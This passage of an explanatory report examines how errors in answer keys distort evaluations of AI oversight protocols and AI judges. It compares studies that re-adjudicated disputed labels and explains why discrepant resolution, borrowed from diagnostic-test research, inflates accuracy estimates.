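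These questions had all passed a strict filter, which required every annotator with unlimited reading time (three or five per question) to choose the key's answer. Unanimous agreement among so few readers evidently still leaves considerable doubt about the answers. From the ratings, the researchers estimated that the best achievable score was about 92.5%. By that estimate, the judges in human debates scored 8.5 points below the achievable maximum, rather than the 16 points that separated them from a perfect score. A year later, Khan and colleagues added a filter for ambiguity, which should have removed many of the arguable questions.

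If the debaters' doubts were spread evenly, about 20 of the 154 human debates were on a doubtful question. The researchers attributed only three mistakes to a bad question. Some of the 20 questions would have been merely arguable, but most judges who were given a doubtful question still seem to have chosen the key's answer.

Michael and colleagues told judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct, so a judge who suspected that the author had made a mistake did best to choose the mistaken answer. This makes the scoring consistent, because the task is to match the key, but it changes what the experiment measures. The researchers acknowledge that such debates become partly about what the author had in mind. They point out that a deployed system would have to settle an ambiguous question according to what its user needs to know.

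### Reopening disputed answers

None of these experiments shows that correcting the answer key changes how oversight protocols rank against each other. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) examined judges that check answers against source passages. Human reviewers went through 88 cases and decided separately whether the automatic label was correct and whether the judge's decision was correct according to the passages. They could therefore reject a label without endorsing the judge's decision. The researchers chose the cases to understand why judges seemed to raise false alarms, so the results don't show how common wrong labels are.

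In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) recalculated the scores of two judges after re-examining disputed labels. The judges were JEV, which is fast and gives verdicts without explanations, and GPT-6, which costs 277 times as much to run. The team took 990 items from three public tests and re-examined all 163 on which either judge differed from the recorded label, along with 20 on which both had matched it. A team member decided each case without seeing the label or the judges' verdicts. A language model then made a second pass, and an author settled the 39 cases where the two passes differed.

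| Test | GPT-6's lead on the recorded labels | GPT-6's lead after human review |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (400 pairs of answers) | 1.3 points | 3.0 points |
| JudgeBench (350 pairs of answers) | 14.6 points | 16.0 points |
| HaluEval (240 answers) | −0.8 points | 2.5 points |

On HaluEval, where judges decide whether the supplied evidence supports an answer, correcting the labels reversed the judges' ranking. JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 86.7% with the original labels, and 95.8% and 98.3% with the corrected ones. Both judges had disagreed with the label on 26 answers, and the reviewers sided with them on 24, which raised both scores equally. The reversal came from the ten answers on which the judges disagreed with each other. JEV matched the original label on six of these and GPT-6 on four, but the reviewers agreed with JEV on two and GPT-6 on eight.

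The change therefore depended on four labels. On the full set of 3,000 HaluEval answers, GPT-6 led by 1.1 points even with the recorded labels, so JEV's original lead was partly due to chance in a small sample. The direction of the corrections is more informative, because the recorded labels understated the stronger judge's advantage on all three tests.

The review could have missed errors in labels that both judges matched. The reviewers checked 20 items with such labels, agreeing with 18 labels, overturning none and remaining undecided on two. With so few items checked, the true rate of wrong labels in this group could still be as high as 14%.

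Li and colleagues also tested a method closer to an oversight protocol. Like the combination in the fact-checking study, it accepts the verdict of the cheaper judge, JEV, when JEV is confident and otherwise uses the stronger judge, GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers from RewardBench and JudgeBench, the method scored 0.9 points higher than GPT-6 alone against the recorded labels. All of that advantage came from 1,100 RewardBench pairs that the human reviewers didn't check. On the RewardBench pairs they did check, their corrections shifted the comparison between JEV and GPT-6 by 1.7 points in GPT-6's favour. Similar corrections to the unchecked pairs would probably affect the combined method less, because it passes JEV's doubtful verdicts to GPT-6, but a shift just over half as large would be enough to put GPT-6 ahead.

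## What experts found when they reviewed disagreements with the key

Researchers who build tests for AI models have rechecked disputed answers far more often than researchers who study oversight. In most of the test builders' reviews, the disagreement with the key came from a model taking the test rather than an overseer. Both are scored the same way, so these reviews still show how often disagreements with the key turn out to be right, and how correcting the key changes scores and rankings.

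### How often the dissenter was right

Holmes, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *RadOnc-GPT*, tested an AI agent that reads cancer patients' hospital records. For one group of patients it had to decide whether radiotherapy had killed part of the jawbone, and for two other groups whether a cancer had returned. Specialist staff had already created an answer key by going through the records of all 395 patients, and the agent disagreed with it on 48. One oncologist per group then reviewed every disagreement. The oncologists attributed 30 disagreements to errors in the key, mostly caused by outdated or wrongly documented information, and 13 to errors by the agent. They couldn't settle the other five.

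Holmes and colleagues dropped those five patients and reported that the agent's accuracy rose from 87.8% to 95.4%. But 13 errors among the remaining 390 patients would give 96.7%. Their results table shows 18 errors by the agent: 14 cases where it wrongly reported a problem and four where it missed one. The five extra errors match the number of undecided cases and appear only in the two groups that had undecided cases. The researchers probably removed these patients from the total but still counted them as errors, in which case 96.7% is the right figure. If the table is correct instead, the key was wrong in only 25 cases, and the share of dissents that were right falls from 63% to 52%.

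A larger review, by Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, covered a test in which a system reads a sentence and picks the right sense of a marked word from a dictionary's list. They ran GPT-5.5 in eight configurations and flagged the 363 of 4,917 questions on which at least six configurations gave a different answer from the key. Three professional lexicographers then chose a sense for each flagged word, without seeing one another's choices or the key's answer. The researchers kept or changed each label to match the sense that at least two lexicographers chose.

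The lexicographers changed 211 labels and upheld 96. The researchers removed the other 56 questions because at least two lexicographers found them unanswerable or all three chose different senses. In a typical correction, the key had marked "week" in "the past week" as a period starting on a Sunday, but all three lexicographers chose the sense that covers any seven days in a row.

Other reviews found the key correct more often. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) re-examined a test in which AI agents build data pipelines, programs that collect data from several sources and reshape it into tables. A scoring program compares each column of the agent's tables with the key. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 660 mismatched columns across 81 failed tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 diagnosed each mismatch, and a data engineer checked every diagnosis and decided what was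 at fault.

The engineer attributed 442 mismatches to the agent and 218 to the test. Most of the 218 were differences in format. For instance, the agent gave Aruba's growth rate as 0.0441 where the key had 4.41. Another 32 came from ambiguous instructions. Only 30 columns of the key contained values that no reasonable reading of the task could produce. One of these columns was supposed to mark posts by the most influential user, but its values made sense only if "most influential" meant having a reputation score of exactly 995, and users with that score ranked 306th.

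Zanoli and colleagues also had three engineers compare 50 columns with the key without knowing how the scoring program had marked them. The engineers confirmed all 15 matches and all 20 answers that a revised version of the program newly accepted. Of the 15 answers that both versions rejected, the engineers thought seven were equivalent to the key. If that rate held for all 474 such columns, flaws in the test would account for about 60% of the mismatches instead of 33%. Fifteen columns are too few to establish this. The researchers also contradict themselves by reporting that neither version agreed with the engineers on any of the 15.

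In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), the models were wrong in most of their disagreements with the human annotators. GPT-4o disagreed on 31 texts and o3-mini on 35. A review of all of them found that the annotators had made the mistake in 13 of GPT-4o's cases and 10 of o3-mini's. In a few others, the annotators and the model were both wrong.

The highest rate comes from a key that an AI model helped write. MedCalc-Bench asks models to calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. GPT-4 extracted the clinical details for the original answers, and a script did the calculations. For *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025), newer AI agents recalculated the answers from the notes alone. Physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed questions, one physician per question,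 in most cases without seeing either answer. Their results matched the new answer on 37 questions, the original on 10, and neither on at least three.

The last two studies in this comparison examined image labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* used an algorithm to flag labels in ten well-known datasets to which a trained model gave low probability, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item they were given. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, had better data, because other researchers had already had people relabel all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, a standard test set, whether or not any model's prediction differed from the label. Guo applied the new labels to ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that an earlier model had failed to recognise, about half of which come from the validation set.

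| Study | Who decided | Disagreements reviewed | Key at fault | Agreements reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | One physician per question | 50 of the most disputed | 80% | None |
| Holmes and colleagues | One oncologist per patient group | All 48 | 63%, or 52% by their table | None |
| Philippov and colleagues | Three lexicographers | 363 flagged by GPT-5.5 | 58%, with another 15% removed | None |
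| *Pervasive Label Errors* | Five crowd workers per item | Flagged labels in ten datasets | 51% on average | 1,000 images, by experts |
| Guo | Human annotators | The best model's errors | 51% | Every image |
| *Argument classification* | The study's reviewers | All 46 disputed texts | 42% for GPT-4o, 29% for o3-mini | None |
| Zanoli and colleagues | One engineer, after an AI's diagnosis | All 660 | 33% | 15 columns |

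### Why the rates differ

Part of the spread comes from how good the dissenter is compared with the key. The word-sense study shows this most clearly, because Philippov and colleagues scored the same answers from old and new systems against the key before and after it was corrected. BEM and ConSeC are specialised systems from 2020 and 2021. The numbers of dissents follow from the accuracies the researchers report on the 4,861 questions they kept.

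| System | Accuracy on the corrected key | Dissents from the earlier key | Dissents that proved right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 79.7% | about 1,010 | 95 (9%) |
| ConSeC | 84.9% | about 770 | 113 (15%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% | about 390 | 177 (45%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | about 400 | 190 (48%) |

Once an overseer is more accurate than the key, more than half of her disagreements with it should be correct. This rule is exact only for questions with two options, but it fits well here. The earlier key was wrong on 211 of the 4,861 questions, so it was 95.7% accurate. GPT-5.5 was almost exactly as accurate, and it was right in almost exactly half of its disagreements with the key.

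These shares depend on which labels the lexicographers reviewed. They saw only labels that GPT-5.5 disputed, which favours GPT-5.5, and every disagreement with an unreviewed label counts as a mistake. Claude Fable 5 is a useful check because Anthropic released it after the labels were flagged, so it had no influence on the selection. Its share is nearly as high as GPT-5.5's.

The oncologists judged the key right for 92.3% of the 390 patients and the hospital agent right for 96.7%, so when only one of them was right, it was more often the agent. The pipeline agent fully matched the key on only 46 of 203 tables, so it's unsurprising that most of its mismatches were its own errors.

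Whether a disagreement with the key is correct depends as much on the choice of items as on the dissenter's skill. Guo found that 11.1% of labels in the full ImageNet set were wrong. The figure was 28% among images where one widely used classifier disagreed with the label, and 61% among the 1,892 images where all 66 classifiers in one group did. Even unanimous disagreement did not prove a label wrong, because the other 39% of those labels were valid. Many of the images with valid labels showed several objects, and the label named one of them.

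This is also why the 80% from the medical risk scores is a poor guide to the rest of that test. Ye and colleagues chose some of the largest disagreements for the physicians to review. For the test as a whole, they estimate that at least 27% of the labels are wrong or belong to questions that the notes can't answer. They got nearly the same figure whether AI agents inspected the original calculations or redid them from scratch. But both sets of agents ran on the same model, so they may have misread some scoring rules in the same way.

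A rate also depends on what the researchers count, so the same review can be quoted to attack a test or to defend it. Flaws in the data-pipeline test accounted for 33% of the mismatched columns, but 83% of the failed tasks contained at least one column mismatched for that reason. Wrong values in the key, as opposed to fussy scoring or vague instructions, accounted for only 4.5% of the mismatches.

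Adjudicators apply their own standards. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people decided cases where AI models disagreed with the recorded labels about whether a text contained a hallucination, a claim its source doesn't support. They chose "hallucination" in 34 of 41 cases from one dataset and 73 of 100 from another, and tended to do so at any hint of inconsistency. The models' accuracy rose on the new labels, but adjudicators this strict will favour a model that flags hallucinations more readily. A similar effect helped GPT-4o in the argument study, where it did better than o3-mini largely because it chose "no argument" more often.

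Another adjudicator might have reached different verdicts. Zanoli and colleagues asked three engineers to work out the correct values for the 30 columns with a faulty key. Any two engineers agreed only 58% of the time on average, and on six columns all three got different results. The researchers removed these columns because they had no reliable answers to replace the faulty ones. Two separate human relabellings of ImageNet agree for 86% of the images on whether the original label is right. The oncologists and physicians each worked alone on their cases, so nobody knows how often a colleague would have disagreed with them.

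### How far scores rose

Correcting the key raised the scores of nearly every model in these studies, often by more than the gap between rival models. The pipeline agent went from 22.7% to 32.5% of tables correct with the same answers. Most of that gain came from the more tolerant scoring program, which alone would have raised the figure to 30.0%. Removing the 30 faulty columns alone would have raised it to 24.6%.

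Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the original MedCalc-Bench answers. The same outputs scored 16 to 23 points higher on the new answers. Some of this gain may be undeserved. Most of the new answers came from agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no physician checked them, so a model that makes the same mistakes as Gemini gets credit for them. Ye and colleagues also left out the 160 questions, of 1,047, on which the agents couldn't agree, and these are probably harder than average.

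In Guo's results, the size of the gain depended on how the key was corrected. Under a lenient rule, which kept ImageNet-Hard's accepted answers and added whatever else the annotators had found in the picture, the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Under a strict rule, which accepted only what the annotators had found, the best model rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The starting points differ because the strict rule applies only to pictures that contain something from ImageNet's list of categories. Under the strict rule, 26% of the model's original errors were rescored as correct, but 13% of its original successes were rescored as errors because it had named something that wasn't in the picture. It had nearly twice as many successes as errors, so the losses almost cancelled the gains.

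Reviewers who look only at a system's disagreements with the key can't find the points it should lose for repeating the key's errors, so the increases they report are probably too large. In the word-sense study, GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost five, but the lexicographers saw only labels that most configurations of GPT-5.5 had rejected, so they had little opportunity to catch it repeating an error. ConSeC, whose answers weren't used to choose the labels for review, gained 113 points and lost 79.

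Wrong labels also lower accuracy when they are used in training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on questions from MedCalc-Bench, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones. Both copies began at 28% on the 50 questions that physicians had worked through. Late in training, the copy trained on the new answers averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%, so both improved, but the first improved more than twice as much. On three other sets of medical questions, its advantage was only about one percentage point.

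### When the order changed

A correction that raises every score by the same amount does not change the ranking. On images, rankings have changed little. Guo compared the order of the 103 models before and after correction using Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Under strict scoring, τ was 0.93, so only three or four in every hundred pairs of models changed order. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

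One conclusion, about 22 models trained on pictures paired with text, was less stable. Guo compared their accuracy on the difficult images in ImageNet-Hard with what their ordinary accuracy would predict. They did 3.7 points worse than predicted with the original labels, but 2.1 points better with the corrected ones. Many of the corrections came from AI judges, however. On the half of the collection that people had relabelled, the models still did worse than predicted after the corrections, by 8.4 points instead of 12.5.

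*Pervasive Label Errors* found that correcting the labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the two image sets on which it compared model rankings, left those rankings essentially unchanged, although the paper is well known for warning that wrong labels can reverse them. Rankings reversed only when the researchers looked solely at the images whose labels they had corrected. On those ImageNet images, the corrections moved a large model called NASNet from first of 34 to 29th and a small one, ResNet-18, from last to first. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on a whole test if mislabelled images made up 9% of it, compared with 2.9% in their version of ImageNet.

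The way the researchers chose these images probably exaggerates the reversal. Their algorithm used ResNet-50's predictions to flag suspicious ImageNet labels, and an image counted as correctable only if crowd workers preferred the label the algorithm proposed. This gave ResNet-50, which rose to second place, an advantage on these images that a close relative such as ResNet-18 would partly share. The researchers flagged CIFAR-10 labels with a model from the VGG family, and the example they highlight is again a small model from that family, VGG-11, beating a larger one.

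Corrections have also erased or widened differences between systems. On the original data-pipeline test, Zanoli and colleagues' main agent beat a simpler one by 46 tables to 41. On the corrected test both scored 66 tables, though not exactly the same ones. In Li and colleagues' comparison of AI judges on JudgeBench, correction widened GPT-6's lead over JEV. Of the 69 answer pairs on which the two judges disagreed, GPT-6 matched the recorded labels on 60 and JEV on nine. The human reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on only one.

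The clearest reversal comes from the word-sense test, which has had three keys. The first was the field's standard for years, other researchers revised it in 2022, and the lexicographers' version followed in 2026. Philippov and colleagues scored the same answers from four systems against all three keys. SANDWiCH is a specialised system for this task, and the other three systems are general-purpose language models.

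| System | Original key | 2022 revision | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |

SANDWiCH leads by a point on the original key but trails by about ten on the corrected key, where two smaller language models also overtake it. This reversal had already happened on the 2022 revision, which predates all three general-purpose models, so GPT-5.5's role in flagging labels can't explain it. Fine distinctions between senses don't explain it either. When the researchers merged nearly identical senses, SANDWiCH led by 0.1 points on the original key and trailed by more than five on the latest one.

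Real systems showed the same pattern as Protocols X and Y. If the latest key is close to the truth, the original key overstated SANDWiCH's accuracy by 1.4 points and understated GPT-5.5's by 10.2. This is probably because specialised systems learn from hand-labelled text and pick up its annotators' habits, which resemble those of the people who wrote the key. Philippov and colleagues tested part of this explanation by having language models relabel the training text for BEM, ConSeC and a third specialised system. After retraining on the new labels, with no other change, all three improved by several points on tests that hadn't been relabelled.

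This may also explain why image rankings hardly moved. Most of the image classifiers that Guo compared had learned from ImageNet's own labels, so they would tend to share the key's errors to a similar degree. SANDWiCH seems to share far more of the key's errors than the general-purpose models do, and that kind of imbalance produced strong bias in the simulated medical tests.

### From models under test to overseers

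Among these systems, only the AI judges were doing an overseer's job, so the percentages in these reviews are a poor guide to how many of an overseer's disagreements with the key will be right. In most debate and consultancy experiments, a capable AI system deliberately argues for the wrong answer. This can persuade an overseer to reject a correct key, a source of error that a model taking a test doesn't face. Experimenters have also tended to remove disputed questions beforehand, which may partly explain why so few of the judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates came from bad questions.

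The relation between skill and correct disagreement should also hold for overseers, because it depends on how accurate the overseer and the key are, not on how the overseer reached her answers. An overseer who relies on a leading model in a subject where that model matches the experts is comparable to GPT-5.5, so the experimenter should expect about half of her disagreements with the key to be right.

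The risk of a reversed ranking depends on which protocols an experiment compares. Debate and consultancy usually involve the same judges and AI models, so they probably repeat the key's errors about equally often, and correcting the key is unlikely to reverse a wide lead. The risk is higher when an experiment compares people working from standard references with people assisted by a new AI model, as with Protocols X and Y, because the first group is more likely to share the key's errors, as SANDWiCH did.

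## Why reviewing only the disagreements inflates accuracy

The oncologists who reviewed RadOnc-GPT's disagreements with the answer key applied the usual remedy for a flawed key. An adjudicator decides which answer is right in each disagreement, and the researchers rescore the system on the revised answers. Medical researchers call this discrepant resolution, or discrepant analysis. It takes little work, because disagreements are usually few, and it corrects real errors. But nobody reviews the answers that match the key, including those that repeat its errors, so the review can raise an overseer's score but never lower it.

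### New tests and an old standard

Researchers evaluate a new medical test by comparing its results with those of the best method already available. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard terms, "index test" for the new test and "reference standard" for the established method. The comparison gives estimates of the index test's sensitivity (the share of ill people it correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly identifies). Both estimates can be wrong if the reference standard misclassifies some patients.

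For chlamydia, a common sexually transmitted infection, the reference standard was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria from a patient's specimen. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) reports that a positive culture was almost always right, but that culture missed some infections. Newer tests detected more infections, either by copying the bacterium's DNA until there was enough to detect or by looking for its antigens, molecules that antibodies recognise. When a new test found an infection that culture had missed, the researchers recorded a false positive, so the test was marked wrong for a correct result, like the overseer who answered "Saturn".

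Laboratories responded by running the new test and culture on every specimen, and a third test, the resolver, wherever the two disagreed. They changed the reference result if the resolver contradicted it. Alonzo and Pepe trace this practice to at least 1984. By 1998 laboratories had also used it to evaluate tests for tuberculosis, gonorrhoea, hepatitis C and herpes. The earliest criticism Alonzo and Pepe cite is Hadgu's 1996 article in *The Lancet*. Their own main objection is that the standard depends on the test it is supposed to judge. The new test's result helps to determine which specimens are retested, so two new tests evaluated on the same specimens could be judged against different standards.

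### Seven patients nobody retested

*Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives a hypothetical example of 220 patients, 51 of whom have a disease. A new test detects 44 of the 51 and wrongly flags one of the 169 healthy patients. An established test detects 40 and wrongly flags four.

The two tests agree on 211 patients and disagree on nine. A perfect resolver agrees with the new test on eight of the nine, so a laboratory using discrepant resolution would correct those eight results and recalculate. The last row of the table shows the average result if the laboratory tosses a coin instead of using the resolver.

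| New test's results | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 86.3% | 99.4% | 96.4% |
| Scored against the established test | 90.9% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| After a perfect resolver settles the disagreements | 97.8% | 100% | 99.5% |
| After a coin toss settles them | 95.5% | 98.6% | 98.0% |

Before the review, the new test's overall accuracy appears half a point too low. Afterwards it appears three points too high, although every correction was right. The new test makes eight errors. The established test makes the same error on seven of those patients, missing six who are ill and flagging one who is healthy. Since the tests agree about these seven, nobody retests them, so the review finds only one of the eight errors.

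The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. Each toss that favours the new test turns a disagreement into an agreement, and the other tosses change nothing. Because the agreements aren't reviewed, none of them can become a disagreement. Sensitivity and specificity both rise, although the coin provides no information about any patient. A higher score after such a review is therefore no evidence that the adjudicators were right.

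### How large the bias can be

In the two years after Hadgu's article, several researchers calculated the bias. Alonzo and Pepe report that Hadgu, Miller, and Lipman and Astles all found that discrepant resolution makes a new test look more accurate than it is, even with a perfect resolver. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, concluded that the bias is usually upward and that its size and direction depend on the accuracy of all three tests. The share of abnormal specimens also matters, especially for estimates of sensitivity when that share is low.

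Alonzo and Pepe demonstrated the effect on sensitivity with data that Wu and colleagues published in 1991. Wu's team had tested 324 specimens from patients at two clinics in China and Taiwan for chlamydia, using culture, a DNA test (PCR) and an antigen test (EIA). Alonzo and Pepe treated the antigen test as the new test. It detected 20 of the 23 infections found by culture, a sensitivity of 87.0%. The antigen test and culture disagreed on ten specimens. Using PCR to settle those disagreements changed the reference result for five specimens, which raised the antigen test's sensitivity to 24 out of 26, or 92.3%.

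Alonzo and Pepe had PCR results for all the specimens, so they could also examine the ones that discrepant resolution would have skipped. Of the 294 specimens that were negative on both other tests, two were positive by PCR. They also scored the antigen test against a composite standard, which counted a specimen as infected if either culture or PCR was positive, regardless of the antigen test's result. The antigen test's sensitivity was 24 out of 29, or 82.8%, which is lower than before any correction. The two infections that both tests had missed account for about two-thirds of the drop from 92.3%. The rest comes from a specimen that was positive by culture but negative by PCR.

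Two specimens out of 294 is less than 1%, but the study had fewer than 30 infections, so two more made a large difference. If PCR had been positive for nine of the 294, the antigen test's sensitivity would have been only 66.7%. Specificity changes far less because so many patients are healthy. Alonzo and Pepe calculated that it would fall only from 99% to 98% even if half of the 294 specimens were infected.

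A resolver that makes mistakes can add to the bias. Alonzo and Pepe were particularly concerned about resolvers whose errors resemble those of the new test, as might happen if one DNA test checked another. An AI adjudicator built on the same model as an overseer's assistant would raise the same concern.

### When reviewing disagreements helps

Leaving a flawed standard uncorrected also produces wrong estimates, and sometimes worse ones. In *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (1998), Green, Black and Johnson compared the bias with and without discrepant resolution, under conditions typical of a DNA-based chlamydia test scored against culture. They found that the bias in specificity was small with discrepant resolution, and generally smaller than without it. The accuracy of the sensitivity estimate depended critically on whether culture ever gave false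 positives.

An invented example illustrates both findings. Of 10,000 patients, 500 are infected. A DNA test detects 450 of them and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 healthy patients, so its true sensitivity is 90% and its true specificity is 99%. Culture detects 400 of the infections and never flags a healthy patient. Its chance of missing an infection is the same whether or not the DNA test detects it.

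The DNA test's specificity appears to be 98.1% when scored against culture, because 90 infections that culture missed count as false alarms. If a perfect resolver reviews the disagreements, the figure rises to the correct 99.0%. Ten infected patients whom both tests missed are still listed as healthy, but they barely affect the figure among more than 9,000 others. The original sensitivity estimate of 90% was already correct, and the review inflates it slightly, to 91.8%.

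Now suppose that culture wrongly flags 1% of healthy patients, which is 95 people. The DNA test correctly clears 94 of them, but the researchers count each as a missed infection, so its apparent sensitivity drops to 72.9%. In the version of the method that Green and colleagues studied, laboratories retested only specimens that were positive on the new test and negative by culture. That leaves culture's 94 false positives uncorrected and raises the estimate only to 77.1%. Retesting disagreements in both directions raises it to 91.9%, which is two points too high, compared with 17 points too low before any retesting.

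More recent theoretical work also gives the method some support. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, compared it with several alternatives and were surprised to find it preferable in some scenarios. Their formulas also show that when two useful tests make their errors independently, scoring one against the other without correction never makes it look better than it is and usually makes it look worse. Shared errors push the estimate upward. Reviewing disagreements is therefore most defensible when the new test shares few errors with the standard, because few errors then go undetected among the unreviewed agreements.

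### The FDA's advice and what laboratories do

In nonbinding guidance completed in 2007, the FDA advises makers of tests with two possible results, such as positive and negative, not to use results revised by discrepant resolution to estimate sensitivity, specificity or agreement. It calls the method "just a more complicated wrong solution". The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even with a perfect resolver. Test makers who want unbiased estimates must also retest at least some of the specimens on which the tests agreed. Those who retest only the disagreements should report the resolver's verdicts separately and leave the original results unchanged.

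If the resolver is perfect, its verdicts still show which of the two tests is right more often. The FDA adds that they can't show by how much. That is true of sensitivity and specificity, because nobody knows how many patients are really ill, but the gap in overall accuracy is easier to find. In the FDA's example, the new test is right in eight of the nine disagreements, so it correctly classifies seven more of the 220 patients than the established test does, however many errors the two share.

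Some laboratories have continued to revise their results. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, which reviewed 209 articles, lists several applications of the method but notes that experts typically advise against it. In one 2009 evaluation, *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay*, a test for the pneumonia-causing bacterium *Chlamydophila pneumoniae* initially had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96%. After the researchers resolved disagreements over just three of the 58 specimens, both figures were 100%. The published counts are also inconsistent. The new test has 12 positive results before the review and 14 afterwards, but retesting specimens by another method shouldn't change the new test's own results.

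Other researchers follow the FDA's approach. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) reports the results of additional tests on the disagreements but doesn't recalculate the panel's performance.

### Rescoring an overseer

For an overseer answering two-option questions, the effect of discrepant resolution is easy to calculate. Suppose a perfect adjudicator reviews all her dissents and nothing else. Where the key is right, the adjudicator upholds it, so she gets a point only if she was correct. Where the key is wrong and she is right, the adjudicator corrects the key and she gains the point. Where she repeats the key's error, there is no dissent to review, and she keeps the point she already had. She therefore gets full marks on every question with a wrong key:

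Revised score = *e* + (1 − *e*)*a*

The formula doesn't contain *b*, her accuracy on the questions where the key is wrong. Subtracting her true accuracy, *T* = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*, gives the amount by which the revised score is too high:

Revised score − *T* = *e*(1 − *b*)

This is the share of all questions on which she and the key make the same mistake. For Protocols X and Y, the results are:

| | Protocol X | Protocol Y | Y's lead |
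|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 87.5% | 93.4% | 5.9 points |
| Scored on the original key | 93.5% | 89.4% | −4.1 points |
| After a perfect adjudicator reviews the dissents | 95.5% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| After a coin toss settles the dissents | 96.75% | 94.7% | −2.05 points |

The perfect adjudicator ranks the protocols correctly but hides most of the difference between them. Y's remaining lead comes entirely from the nine extra questions it answers correctly where the key is right. Its 50 extra correct answers where the key is wrong add nothing to the lead, because X gets points for repeating the key's errors on those questions. An experimenter who saw this 0.9-point lead might reasonably conclude that the AI assistant made little difference.

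These figures assume that each protocol gets its own review. X's disagreements reveal 20 errors in the key and Y's reveal 70, so the experimenters score the two protocols against different keys. Li and colleagues avoided this by scoring both of their AI judges on the same corrected labels.

The review can also make the estimate for a single overseer worse. X's score goes from 6.0 points too high to 8.0 points too high, while Y's goes from 4.0 points too low to 3.0 points too high. When each question has two options, a perfect review brings the score closer to the truth only if the overseer is right on more than two-thirds of the questions where the key is wrong. Y is right on 70% of them.

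The bias is smaller when there are more possible answers. If an overseer and the key give different wrong answers, the adjudicator sees the disagreement and marks both wrong. The revised score is then too high by only *em*, where *m* is how often the overseer repeats the key's error on the flawed questions. Suppose the questions have four options and 60% of wrong answers on the flawed questions match the key, the rate of clustering that Kim and colleagues found among AI models. X's revised score would be 92.3% and Y's 95.2%, a lead of 2.9 points. For questions that can have any number or phrase as an answer, *m* may be close to zero, and the revised score would then be close to the truth if the adjudicator made no mistakes.

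### Adjudicators who make mistakes

A coin toss gives each protocol a point for half of its dissents on average, so X gains 32.5 points from its 65 dissents and Y gains 53 from its 106. This halves the gap between their original scores without changing the order. X does better with the coin than with the perfect adjudicator, which rejects the 45 of X's 65 dissents that are wrong.

Most human adjudicators perform between chance and perfect accuracy. If an adjudicator decides a share *q* of disputes correctly, whichever side is right, Y's lead in percentage points is 5.9*q* − 5.0, so Y leads only if the adjudicator is right at least 85% of the time. That is hard to achieve on questions that the key's writers already got wrong, as the engineers' disagreements over the faulty columns in the data-pipeline test suggest.

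Even with a perfect adjudicator, the revised score can rank the protocols in the wrong order. It ranks them only by their accuracy on questions where the key is right, so a small loss on those questions outweighs any gain on the flawed ones. Suppose Y answered 854 of the 900 sound questions correctly instead of 864, with everything else unchanged. Its true accuracy would be 92.4%, 4.9 points above X's, but its revised score would be 95.4%, just below X's 95.5%.

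An overseer who is willing to overrule the textbooks when they are wrong could plausibly score lower than one who accepts everything they say. She will sometimes overrule them when they are right, and discrepant resolution counts those mistakes against her while giving her no advantage over the other overseer for her correct disagreements.

For the same reason, a developer can't rely on the revised score to detect a model that has learned to copy the key. In the earlier training example, Protocol Y's AI overseer lost seven points of true accuracy by learning to repeat the key's errors, but its revised score would be 96.4% both before and after training.

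### RadOnc-GPT's 347 agreements

The oncologists reviewed the 48 patients on whom RadOnc-GPT and the key disagreed, but nobody rechecked the 347 on whom they agreed. RadOnc-GPT's revised accuracy is 96.7% if the five undecided cases are left out and all 347 agreements are correct. For equivocal test results, the FDA suggests calculating performance twice, counting them first one way and then the other. Doing this for the five undecided cases gives a range of 95.4% to 96.7%, so they make little difference.

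Shared errors could matter more. The oncologists found 30 patients for whom the agent was right and the key was wrong. The number for whom both were wrong depends on how often the agent avoided the key's errors:

| Share of the key's errors that the agent avoided | Shared errors among the 347 | Agent's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 97% (errors unrelated to the key's) | 1 | 96.4% |
| 70% (as with Protocol Y) | 13 | 93.3% |
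| 50% | 30 | 89.0% |

The first row is probably too optimistic. The agent and the staff who wrote the key both worked from patients' hospital records. If a record omitted that a cancer had returned, both would probably miss it. These shared misses would reduce the agent's sensitivity most, as the two missed infections did for the antigen test.

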